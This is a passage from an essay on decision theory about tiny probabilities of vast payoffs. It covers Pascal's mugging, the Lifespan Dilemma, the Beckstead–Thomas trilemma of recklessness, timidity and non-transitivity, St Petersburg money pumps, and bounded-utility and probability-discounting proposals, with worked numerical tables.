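This avoids a trap for people who round every small probability down to zero. Gwern describes a friend who ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. A swindler offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying the friend a penny on 1 to 19 and taking everything the friend owns on a 20. Because the friend ignores the chance of a 20, the offer looks like free pennies. Kaczmarek's agent would see the danger, since there's nothing outlandish about rolling a 20. The proposal still permits agents to neglect outcomes they regard as possible, and Kaczmarek accepts that a warlord could lie about the medicine.

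### Numbers chosen to exploit

The simplest reason to doubt a huge promise is that a swindler may have picked the number because it persuades people to pay. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) compares this with ordinary robbery. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people paid when threatened with those. Similarly, an agent that pays more when promised more can expect swindlers to make it larger promises.

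The essay recommends giving no extra weight to a larger number when its only basis is someone's word. An agent can still care more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000 if it can check the calculation. It can also pay the mugger who tears open the sky, since anyone with that power has easier ways to get five dollars than lying.

For ordinary sums, this suspicion could easily make the probability you assign to being paid fall faster than the promised amount grows. Suppose one in 100 people who promise $100 is honest, but only one in 10 million people who promise $1,000,000 is, because swindlers prefer bigger promises. The second promise is 10,000 times larger but 100,000 times less likely to be kept, so its expected value is a tenth of the first's.

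But suspicion can't keep growing as fast as the promise, because the number of liars per honest promiser would have to grow just as fast, and there aren't a googolplex liars. A commenter on the essay raises the related objection that, without a leverage penalty, the small chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any real-world harm from encouraging swindlers.

The large number can also come from someone other than the mugger. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub hands Pascal published research suggesting that ten quadrillion people could live in the future. The stranger says that buying him a pint will keep a brewery's vaccine plant running and so prevent a plague from causing human extinction. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the vaccine story one in a million. Together these make a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion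 lives, or ten expected lives saved for the price of a drink. Pascal has good reason to distrust the brewery story, but the stranger didn't invent the number of future lives.

### What a promiser who knows the schedule would offer

Gwern considers the promiser's strategy. If the agent's belief falls more slowly than the promise grows, the promiser can keep raising the offer until the agent accepts. If belief falls faster, the promiser can split the offer into smaller promises. For example, an agent with a = 2 would pay at most $1 for a promise of $100, but if it judged each promise separately, it would pay up to $5 for each of five $20 promises, or $25 in all.

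Gwern concludes that belief should fall in exact proportion to the promise, because an agent would then give the same answer to one large offer as to many small ones. That holds if belief depends on how much the promiser offers per dollar requested, but not if it depends only on the promised sum, as in the power law. Under the power law, splitting a promise into n equal parts multiplies its total expected value by nᵃ, so an agent with a = 1 values five promises of $20 at $5 in total and one promise of $100 at $1.

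Yudkowsky illustrates the same gap with a joke. A man thinks there is a 1/N chance that the mugger will save N lives for $5. He asks whether the mugger would save N/500 lives for a penny instead. He considers this smaller promise 500 times as likely to be kept, so he gets the same expected benefit for a 500th of the price. Within the power law, splitting is pointless only when a = 0, the schedule under which Pascal lost his wallet.

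If belief depends on the amount promised per dollar requested, the same promise strangely becomes more credible when the promiser asks for more money. Gwern argues that the agent's losses would still be limited, because each broken promise would reduce its trust until it refused to deal. But an agent that starts out slightly too trusting might hand over everything it owns on the first offer.

A better defence against splitting is to judge the odds by the total one person has promised. If a stranger will make either all five payments of $20 or none, the agent should consider them no more likely than a single payment of $100.

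Even then, a swindler can profit from promising less. Suppose he never pays anyone and knows that the agent has a = 2. He sells it a promise of $100 for nearly $1, then charges nearly $4 to replace it with a promise of $20, and nearly $5 more to cut that to $10. Each replacement trades payoff size for probability and raises expected value by the agent's own figures. The agent has paid almost $10 for a promise it considers certain to be kept, and will get nothing. Its schedule may have been accurate for people who base their promises on what they can afford to pay, but this swindler based his on what the agent would believe.

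## What happens when the trades run towards larger and less likely payoffs?

The swindler who kept shrinking his promise was selling trades towards smaller but more likely payoffs. In the best-known puzzles about long series of trades, the agent instead gives up a little probability at each step for a far larger payoff.

### Two long series of offers

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) begins with a customer who has an 80% chance of living for N years, where N is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For one penny, a salesman offers a 79.99992% chance of living for 10ᴺ years instead, which is 99.9999% of the original 80%.

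The next offer does the same thing to the new lifespan, cuts the chance by another one part in a million, and is free. The customer keeps accepting until the chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes roughly 2.3 billion trades, or 73 years at one trade a second. By then the promised lifespan is a tower of exponents about 2.3 billion tens high. The salesman then offers the original 80% chance of N years for another penny, and the customer accepts, returning to the starting position with two cents less.

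The salesman next raises the lifespan to a tower of ten tens for free, then asks a penny to raise it to a tower whose height is that number. This time the chance would fall by only one part in ten billion. The customer refuses, and the salesman replies that this is a much better bargain than the ones the customer accepted before.

Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who used it against unbounded utility. Dai argued that an agent whose utility for lifespan has no upper bound must be willing to trade an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of some longer one. Yudkowsky added the series of small steps, so that anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step they would refuse. He admitted that the dilemma confused him.

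*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a simpler series. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n trades, the ticket gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. The person makes 50,000 trades in an hour, is left with almost no chance of any extra life, and dies that night.

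| Trades made | Years promised | Chance of getting them | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% | 9 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 | 4.5 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁵ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

*Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that someone who stopped after ten trades would have had a 99% chance of ten billion happy years.

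### Why the series has no natural end

If utility is proportional to years of life, each of the devil's trades multiplies utility by 10 and divides the probability by about 1.001, so they all pass the ratio test easily.

These trades can continue indefinitely, unlike trades towards higher probability, because the number of years can always grow and the chance can always shrink.

Caring less about each extra year does not necessarily help. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of zeros in the number of years, which is roughly the logarithm of its lifespan. Each of the devil's trades adds one zero, which is a smaller proportional gain each time. Once the agent has about a thousand zeros, another one no longer makes up for losing 0.1% of the probability, so the agent stops after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of success. But the devil could then square the number of years in each trade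 instead of multiplying it by 10. Squaring doubles the number of zeros, so the agent would accept every time. Yudkowsky's salesman also addresses this kind of utility, telling the customer that even the logarithm of the lifespan jumps from ten billion to N on the first trade.

The same trick works on any agent with unbounded utility, because some payoff is always large enough to make up for the probability that the next trade removes. Only a ceiling on utility guarantees that the offers eventually stop being worth taking.

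If the agent's utility is proportional to years of life and it believes the devil, each trade raises its expected value. It will almost certainly die that night, but it would refuse to swap its final ticket for the original one, so by its own standards it has not been swindled.

### Paying to come back

Yudkowsky's customer did swap back, which an agent with transitive preferences could not do. If such an agent strictly prefers each gamble in a series to the one before, it must strictly prefer the last to the first, so it cannot also strictly prefer the first to the last. If the customer prefers each gamble to the one before but pays to exchange the last for the first, their preferences therefore form a cycle.

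This makes the customer a money pump, like the academic with the three contracts, and the salesman can charge another two cents each time he runs the series.

An expected value maximiser avoids this loop as long as its utilities stay fixed, so nobody can charge it both for going up the devil's series and for coming back down.

### The trilemma

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests simply refusing some step, even if the choice of step is arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who wants to avoid the final gamble must either do something like this or give up transitivity. On their account, every way of ranking prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

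- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however small, there is some finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight drop from p to q such that no payoff y, however large, makes a chance q of y better than a chance p of x.
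- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof assumes that a ranking is transitive and not timid, and shows that it must be reckless. Take any sure payoff x and any target probability, say one in a trillion. Because the ranking isn't timid, there is some definition of "slight" on which a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Suppose a drop of 0.1% counts as slight. Then there is a payoff x₁ such that a 99.9% chance of x₁ is better than x for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a 99.8001% chance of x₂ is better still, and so on. After 27,618 steps, the probability is below one in a trillion, and the last drop can be made smaller to land exactly on the target. By transitivity, the final prospect is better than x for certain. The same method works for any payoff and any target, so the ranking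 is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas require every probability to have some range around it that counts as close, and closeness to work in both directions. This ensures that the series can cross any supposed threshold, rather than only approaching it through smaller and smaller permitted drops. Once the series is close enough, one slight drop reaches the threshold and another goes below it.

The proof doesn't multiply probabilities by utilities, so rejecting expected value theory isn't enough to avoid its conclusion. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when its utility is unbounded. However small p is, an unbounded utility function gives some payoff y more than 1/p times the utility of x, so a chance p of y has a higher expected value than x for certain. If utility is bounded, no payoff can compensate for a small enough p.

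In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious agents can give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. They value a chance p of y at r(p) × u(y), where r(p) may be much smaller than p. But if r(p) is above zero and the utility u is unbounded, such an agent will still give up any sure payoff for a chance p of a large enough y, so even a very cautious one is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas don't say which of the three to accept. Temkin and others have defended giving up transitivity, but that exposes the agent to the salesman's loop. Timidity also has drawbacks, such as refusing an enormous improvement to avoid a minuscule extra risk. Most of the recent debate is therefore about whether recklessness, which many authors call fanaticism, is as bad as it seems.

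### An argument for recklessness

The trilemma supports recklessness only if timidity seems worse. Another argument is meant to establish recklessness directly from two principles, neither of which is about small probabilities.

The first principle, stochastic dominance, says that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of success and more likely to reach some level. The second, separability, says that things the agent cannot affect, such as the uncertain condition of a distant galaxy, shouldn't change which option is better.

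*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) illustrates the argument with a 20% chance, which keeps the table short. One option is certain to create one happy life, and the other has a 20% chance of creating 1,000. A random event with five equally likely results determines both whether the second option succeeds and how many happy lives there are in a distant galaxy.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
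|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With the galaxy included, the safe option gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lives. The long shot gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance. By separability, it must also be better without the galaxy.

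With a million equally likely results instead of five, the same reasoning favours a one in a million chance of 1,000,001 lives over one life for certain. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives would start to prefer the gamble at exactly that payoff. The argument extends to larger sure payoffs and smaller probabilities by adding more results to the table, so the two principles together imply recklessness.

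But the two principles contradict each other, and the contradiction comes from a gamble that also provides the main argument against recklessness.

### The St Petersburg game

The coin-tossing game that Bernoulli and Cramer discussed is now called the St Petersburg game. The modern version pays in utility instead of ducats, so their formulas can't reduce its worth. The player gets 2 units if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

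An agent with unbounded utility therefore ranks the game above any sure payoff, including every payoff the game could deliver, so the agent will be disappointed with any result.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness creates such gambles even without expected value theory. For any payoff x₀, a reckless agent has some x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, some x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. These payoffs can be combined into one gamble with a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ. The gamble is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. This holds for every n, so the gamble is better than getting any one of its possible outcomes for certain.

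This breaks the very plausible principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. The principle would make a St Petersburg game better than itself, and it would make each of two separate St Petersburg games with identical odds better than the other.

It also means that no series of trades towards probability can take an expected value maximiser from the St Petersburg game to a finite sure payoff. The final payoff's utility would have to exceed the expected value the agent started with, which is infinite. The agent would therefore keep its ticket to the game even if offered a sure million years or a sure 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

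A seller can exploit that loyalty. Barrett describes an agent that values money in proportion to its amount and holds a St Petersburg ticket paying $2, $4, $8 and so on. The seller offers to swap it for a second ticket, settled by a different coin, that pays one dollar more at each stage. The second ticket is clearly better, so the agent pays a small fee to swap. Suppose the second coin is then tossed and the new ticket turns out to be worth $17. The agent prefers its old ticket to any sum of money, so it will pay whatever the seller asks to swap back. It ends up with its original ticket, having paid two fees. Barrett says that an agent who looks ahead faces a similar money pump.

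An expected value maximiser with fixed utilities is safe from finite money pumps only if its expected values are finite. If a ticket's expected value is finite, at least one of its possible results must be worth that much or more, so the agent isn't guaranteed to want to swap back.

Recklessness also commits an agent to pursuing infinite payoffs. Suppose it prefers a one in a trillion chance of some enormous finite lifespan to a hundred years for certain. Living forever would be better still, so it must also prefer a one in a trillion chance of living forever to the hundred years. The same reasoning works for any nonzero probability and any finite lifespan, so an agent that thinks something has even the slightest chance of letting it live forever would give up any finite life to pursue it.

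### Why the argument for recklessness breaks down

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) uses St Petersburg games to show that separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Game W creates 2, 4, 8 and so on lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Games X and Y have the same probabilities, but each creates one life fewer in every outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). By stochastic dominance, W is better than X and better than Y. So, by separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

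Russell then links the games with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap places. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, with a ½ chance of one life, a ¼ chance of three, and so on. But however the coins land, X and Y together create exactly twice as many lives as W, the same as two copies of W, so the supposedly better pair is no better.

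Defenders of recklessness can restrict separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and is strong enough for the argument in the table. Russell objects that the reason for believing it, that distant events we can't affect shouldn't matter, supports the unrestricted principle equally well. Barrett adds that we can't rule out that someone in a distant galaxy has played a St Petersburg game. If there is any chance of that, the restricted principle doesn't apply to real choices.

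I find this a strong objection to the argument, but it doesn't refute recklessness. A principle that fails for infinite gambles can still be reliable for finite ones, and Russell leaves open whether that is true here.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett rejects recklessness and asks whether anything forces a moderate person to accept it. In one of his cases, a donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected payoff of a billion lives, but Barrett thinks the donor should save the thousand because such a small chance is negligible.

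Ignoring negligible chances requires a threshold for what counts as negligible, and any exact figure looks arbitrary. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, Condorcet 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 1 in two quadrillion. With any such threshold, someone offered a series of trades like the devil's would have to stop abruptly at one particular trade.

Barrett replies that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible chances is vague. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, no 0.1% cut seems to make a chance negligible, yet a chance of 1 in 10²¹ plainly is negligible. This explains why each of the devil's offers looks attractive while the last ticket looks terrible. It doesn't tell the dying person when to stop, though they could reasonably stop anywhere in the range where it is unclear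 whether the chance is negligible.

It is harder to decide which small chances to ignore. One version of the view ignores the extreme best and worst results of each prospect. But suppose there is already a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. That outcome is then too likely to ignore, so the extra 10⁻¹⁸ chance from the research counts in full and the donor should fund it after all. Barrett prefers to ignore small chances that the agent's own choice will make an enormous difference, which favours saving the thousand lives with or without the 1% chance.

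That version has a serious weakness in the kind of series this section began with. The agent compares each new ticket with the one it holds, and the extra risk in any single trade is small enough to ignore, so it keeps paying to trade until its remaining chance is negligible. A sure year of life then looks much better, and the agent pays to go back. Barrett acknowledges this and says that vagueness can't prevent it.

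His defence is that reckless agents face a worse money pump, because they will pay any finite sum to recover a St Petersburg ticket. He is right about the size of the loss, but their pump needs a gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs, while Barrett's agent can lose money in a finite series of trades. The comparison therefore seems to favour moderation little, if at all.

### Tarsney's middle position

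Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the problem isn't limited to Barrett's version of the view. Real choices are more often like voting, where a good outcome already has a substantial probability and the agent can raise it very slightly. They rarely set a sure payoff against a tiny chance of a huge one. Someone who objects to long shots should presumably also prefer a sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability. Tarsney proves that this policy leads to a cycle of preferences, provided that every outcome can be improved and that the agent prefers better sure outcomes to worse ones.

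To see how the cycle arises, suppose a wheel has three equally likely results, and an agent ignores any loss that has only a one in three chance. (A realistic threshold would need a wheel with vastly more results.) Each trade adds a happy year to every result, then cuts the best result to zero.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 years | 1 year | 0 years |
| After one trade | 0 years | 2 years | 1 year |
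| After two trades | 1 year | 0 years | 2 years |
| After three trades | 2 years | 1 year | 0 years |

The agent accepts each trade because the extra year is certain and the loss is improbable. After three trades it is back where it started. With a million possible results, each trade would have a one in a million chance of a loss, but a million trades would still return the agent to where it started.

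Tarsney concludes that rationality requires neither recklessness nor its opposite, a position called permissivism. By 2026 Tarsney had added two limits. Full recklessness is irrational because of the St Petersburg pump, and a blanket refusal to give weight to small shifts in probability is irrational because of the cycle. Between those limits, an agent may have bounded utility with any ceiling. It may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of prospects it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

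An agent with incomplete preferences could take some of the devil's trades without deciding in advance where to stop. But it may not adopt a plan that is sure to leave it worse off than another plan it could have followed. Taking every trade and then paying to get the original ticket back is such a plan, because refusing them all would have left the agent with the same ticket and more money.

Permissivism doesn't escape the trilemma. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it isn't reckless, there must be some slight drop in probability for which no larger payoff makes the trade definitely better, and Beckstead and Thomas count that as timidity. But the agent needn't think that refusing the trade is better either, which makes its timidity easier to accept. However, permissivism gives the dying person very little advice, since it allows them to stop after ten trades or after ten thousand.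 Tarsney concedes that some readers will find this too permissive.

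## Why would a cautious agent give up almost all of a payoff for slightly better odds?

At some point in the devil's series, a timid agent holds a smaller, likelier prospect and turns down any larger one at slightly worse odds. Because it prefers the likelier prospect, an agent that started with the larger one would swap it for the smaller, however large the payoff it gave up. This trade towards probability can remove nearly all of the expected payoff while raising the expected value.

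A cautious agent may make this trade because its utility has a ceiling, because it weights probabilities in a risk-averse way, or because it ignores very small chances.

### A ceiling on utility

Suppose an agent's utility for x more years of life is

u(x) = x / (x + 100).

A hundred years has a utility of 0.5, and no number of years reaches 1. The agent starts with a 90% chance of a billion years, and someone makes it two offers. (The numbers are invented.)

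| Prospect | Utility of the payoff | Expected value | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years at 90% | 0.9999999 | 0.9000 | 900 million |
| 10,000 years at 91% | 0.9901 | 0.9010 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 years for certain | 0.9091 | 0.9091 | 1,000 |

Both trades pass the ratio test. The first removes 99.999% of the years but only 1% of the utility, and the 1.1% increase in probability is just enough to make up for that loss. This agent prefers a 91% chance of anything over 9,000 years to a 90% chance of any number of years, because a 90% chance can never have an expected utility above 0.9.

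The agent is timid about only some trades. It would accept the first five that the devil offered in the previous section and refuse the sixth, leaving it with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years.

Beckstead and Thomas describe two ways to interpret a ceiling on utility. Extra years might add less and less good to a life, as the philosopher Bernard Williams argued. Or each year might be as good as the last, but the agent might be so averse to gambling with that good that its utility has a ceiling anyway. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't produce a ceiling, since square-root and logarithmic utility functions both grow without limit.

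*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) points out that a ceiling on utility is the orthodox view in decision theory. It follows from the continuity axiom if the agent has to rank gambles with infinitely many possible results. Without a ceiling, a St Petersburg game can have infinite expected utility. The agent prefers this game to a modest sure payoff, and the modest payoff to nothing. Continuity then requires that some mixture of the game and nothing be worse than the modest payoff. But any chance of playing the game, even one in a trillion, has infinite expected utility, so no such mixture exists.

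### Squaring the probabilities

Buchak's cautious agents multiply the utility of a payoff by r(p), a function of its probability p, instead of by p itself. If r(p) = p² and utility equals years of life, a 50% chance of 100 years is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. The agent therefore swaps that chance for 30 years for certain, even though the swap lowers its expected years of life from 50 to 30.

This agent wouldn't give up a billion years for slightly better odds. Going from 90% to 91% raises the squared probability by only 2.2%, so the agent would give up at most about 2% of the payoff. Its expected payoff falls sharply only when the probability starts low and rises a lot. For example, a 0.1% chance of a million years is worth one year to this agent, so a series of trades could take it from 1,000 expected years to just over one sure year.

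An agent with square-root utility could give up just as much of the payoff as an agent who follows Buchak's rule. The two agree on gambles with a single prize, since ranking such gambles by p² × x gives the same order as ranking them by p × √x. They can disagree when a gamble has several prizes. Buchak's rule counts the guaranteed minimum in full and reduces the weight only of the possible improvements on it.

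An agent that squares probabilities can still be reckless if its utility has no upper limit. Squaring turns a one-in-a-million chance into one in a trillion, but the agent will still prefer that chance to a guaranteed payoff if the prize is more than a trillion times as large.

### Ignoring small chances

In 1714, Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Philosophers now call this Nicolausian discounting. Suppose an agent treats probabilities below one in a million as zero, and its utility equals the number of lives it saves. It would give up a slightly less than one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives for a slightly more than one-in-a-million chance of saving one.

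The next table compares the three kinds of caution. Utility equals years of life for the second and third agents.

| Offer | Bounded utility | Squared probabilities | One in a million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a billion years at 90% for 10,000 years at 91% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Swap 100 years at 50% for 30 years for certain | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Swap a billion years at just under one in a million for one year at just over one in a million | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

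A threshold is attractive partly because it gives the St Petersburg game a sensible price. If the game pays in dollars, a threshold of one in a billion leaves about 30 results to count, each adding $1 to the expected payoff. *In Defense of Timidity*, a paper presented at McGill University in 2024, also appeals to the law of large numbers. The devil's last ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so its holder would need sextillions of tries before the wins made up for the losses, and the devil offers only one. But a single coin toss doesn't average out either, and nobody thinks we should ignore a 50% chance.

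Deleting unlikely outcomes doesn't work, because sometimes every outcome is unlikely. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some huge N and pays that many dollars. If N is ten million, each result has a probability of about one in ten million. The game is worth playing, but an agent that ignores anything less likely than a threshold of one in a million would ignore every result. Which outcomes the agent ignores also depends on how finely it describes them. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in millions of slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability.

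Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring extreme results instead of unlikely ones. They call this tail discounting:

- A payoff is in the left tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below the threshold.
- A payoff is in the right tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the threshold.
- The agent compares prospects by their expected value given that the result is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

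In Pruss's game, this removes about ten results at each end and leaves a game worth about $5 million. Pruss's own version is similar but replaces extreme results with the nearest acceptable value instead of removing them.

Pruss also suggests applying the rule to whole policies. Suppose someone will receive 10,000 offers over a lifetime, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of an enormous benefit. Each chance is small enough to ignore, but a policy of accepting them all has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying off at least once, which is too large to ignore.

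Under tail discounting, a chance of saving one life that is just above the threshold still beats a chance of saving any number of lives that is just below it. Tail discounting also doesn't rule out all long shots. With a threshold of 10 in a million, an agent with unbounded utility would give up any sure payoff for an 11 in a million chance of a large enough one.

Ignoring very small probabilities also makes no difference to how an agent treats small shifts in middling probabilities, as Tarsney points out. An agent with a one in a million threshold ignores a one in a billion chance of ten billion years if that is its only chance of getting them. But if it already has a 50% chance of ten billion years, it will give up a sure extra year to raise that chance by one in a billion, because the increase adds ten expected years. Tarsney argues that bounded utility can have a similar problem if the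 bound is high.

### A thousand improvements

The main argument against timidity is that it makes agents refuse what look like obvious improvements. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which saves 1,000 lives. Someone then offers to change the prize so that a golden ticket would save 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. The next change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and cut the 999 to 998, and so on.

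Each change multiplies the likely number of lives saved by ten, and at worst one fewer person survives. After 1,000 changes, the golden ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99% of the time and nobody otherwise. The overall chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. If every change is an improvement, then by transitivity the last raffle is better than the first. A timid agent that prefers the first raffle must therefore reject at least one change.

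It seems implausible that lives lose most of their importance after the first 1,000, but Alex Mennen argued in a 2022 comment on Beckstead and Thomas that an agent with bounded utility will deny that the raffles keep getting better if the series starts from a large enough number. The agent does so for the same reason that it eventually refuses the devil's trades.

The earlier formula, applied to lives saved, confirms this. If the golden ticket starts at 1,000 lives, the agent prefers the last raffle, because 1,000 lives is well short of the ceiling. If it starts at 10,000 lives and there are 10,000 changes, the agent prefers the first raffle to the last. It accepts six changes and refuses the seventh, which would raise the larger payoff from ten billion lives to a hundred billion and cut the smaller one from 9,994 to 9,993. At that point, the agent values a 9.9% chance of another ninety billion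 lives less than a 0.1% chance of one life.

So the bounded agent is consistent, but the seventh change still looks just as much like an improvement. Tail discounting can do worse. If the chance of a golden ticket is just over one in a million and 99% of that chance is just under one in a million, the agent refuses even the first change, because it ignores the likely gain of 9,000 lives and counts only the possible loss of one.

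A ceiling can also make an agent sacrifice a huge payoff when the odds don't change. Kosonen compares two coin tosses. The first produces many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second produces vastly more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the values of both numbers of lives are close enough to the ceiling, the agent picks the first toss to avoid the extra headache. If bad outcomes also have a floor, an agent near it would accept a chance of vastly more unhappy lives in return for an equal chance of one more lollipop.

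Mennen accepts a similar conclusion about years of life if the numbers are large enough, but the conclusion about the lollipop is much harder to accept. The continuity argument for a ceiling supports a floor equally well, so it gives an agent no reason to keep the ceiling and drop the floor.

### Lives that nobody can affect

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes our choices depend on remote events. Suppose that if a certain event happens, with probability p, then n people will live in a distant galaxy whatever we do. We can choose between two projects here:

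- The small project creates n lives if a different event happens. Its probability, q, is less than a trillionth of p.
- The large project creates a trillion times as many lives if the first event happens.

A timid agent may not rank the large project above the small one, even though the large project seems obviously better, with over a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives. This can happen when the agent also counts the distant lives. The small project gives a p + q chance that n people will live somewhere, while the large one gives only a p chance that anyone will, though many more people would then live. For some values of n, p and q, a timid agent thinks no increase in numbers can make up for the slight drop in probability from p + q to p.

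The dependence is easier to see with bounded utility. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world's utility would be near its upper bound, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas think this is absurd. They also describe a utopia whose historians can't rule out that the past was secretly horrible. An agent there may prefer an action that helps a few people only if the past was horrible, which is unlikely, to one that helps everyone if the past was good, which is almost certain.

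Mennen thinks it is reasonable to focus on situations where value isn't already near its maximum. He also suggests that creating a life is worth much less if someone far away is already living an identical one. He may be right that duplicates add less, but that is no reason to think that relieving a poor person's suffering matters less because strangers once lived well.

Russell found that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, so we can't always leave unaffected events out of our rankings. But Beckstead and Thomas don't rely on separability as a general rule, and they allow that modest violations of it might be acceptable. They object to a case in which one project appears to be better by a factor of a trillion on both counts.

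*In Defense of Timidity* sets aside bounded utility as implausible for lives but defends discounting. It argues that the distant galaxy is a distraction, because the n lives could equally be new Harry Potter characters, and nobody would conclude that discounting depends on fictional characters. The ranking changes only because removing a shared outcome moves a prospect across the threshold. This explanation is correct, but it concedes the main complaint, which is that something common to every option changes which option is best. The paper also responds by moving the threshold.

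### Moving the threshold

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* objects that anyone who avoids recklessness must either rank similar pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, an agent with a sharp probability threshold can prefer avoiding a mosquito bite with a probability just above the threshold to creating 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives with a probability just below it.

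*In Defense of Timidity* replies that "tiny probability" is vague, like "tall". A six-foot person is tall in the general population but short among professional basketball players. The paper therefore places a fixed threshold inside a range. If the threshold is one in a trillion, the range might run from one in a billion down to one in a quadrillion. The agent never ignores chances above the range and always ignores those below it. Within the range, it can move the threshold when a far more valuable prospect lies just below it, or when two similar payoffs have nearly equal chances. The agent also ignores trivial payoffs, such as avoiding a mosquito bite.

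These adjustments fix each example taken alone. In the distant galaxy case, raising or lowering the threshold by q puts both projects on the same side of it, and the large project wins. But the agent chooses the threshold separately for each comparison, and that can make its preferences go round in a circle. Consider three prospects:

| Prospect | Lives saved | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 in a trillion |
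| B | 1 billion | 1 in 2 trillion |
| C | 10³⁰ | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

When the agent compares A with B, it lowers the threshold because B has a far higher expected payoff, so it prefers B. B and C are both below the fixed threshold, so the agent breaks the tie by expected payoff and prefers C. But C is below the whole range, so the agent must ignore C when comparing it with A, and it prefers A. These preferences form a cycle, which leaves the agent open to a money pump.

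Using a single threshold for all three prospects stops the cycle but brings back the sharp edge. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either produces fanatical choices of its own or leads to cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. The cycle among A, B and C suggests that the range threshold faces this dilemma too.

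Kosonen objects that discounting violates continuity. If a prospect's chance is exactly at the threshold, mixing in even the slightest extra chance of nothing makes the agent ignore the prospect. *In Defense of Timidity* proposes replacing the sudden cut with a smooth curve, so that a chance gradually loses weight as it shrinks. This can remove the jump, but it leaves open whether the weight ever reaches zero. If the weight stays above zero for every positive chance, the agent, like Buchak's, is reckless unless its utility is bounded. If the weight reaches zero at some small chance, no payoff, however large, can matter at or below that chance.

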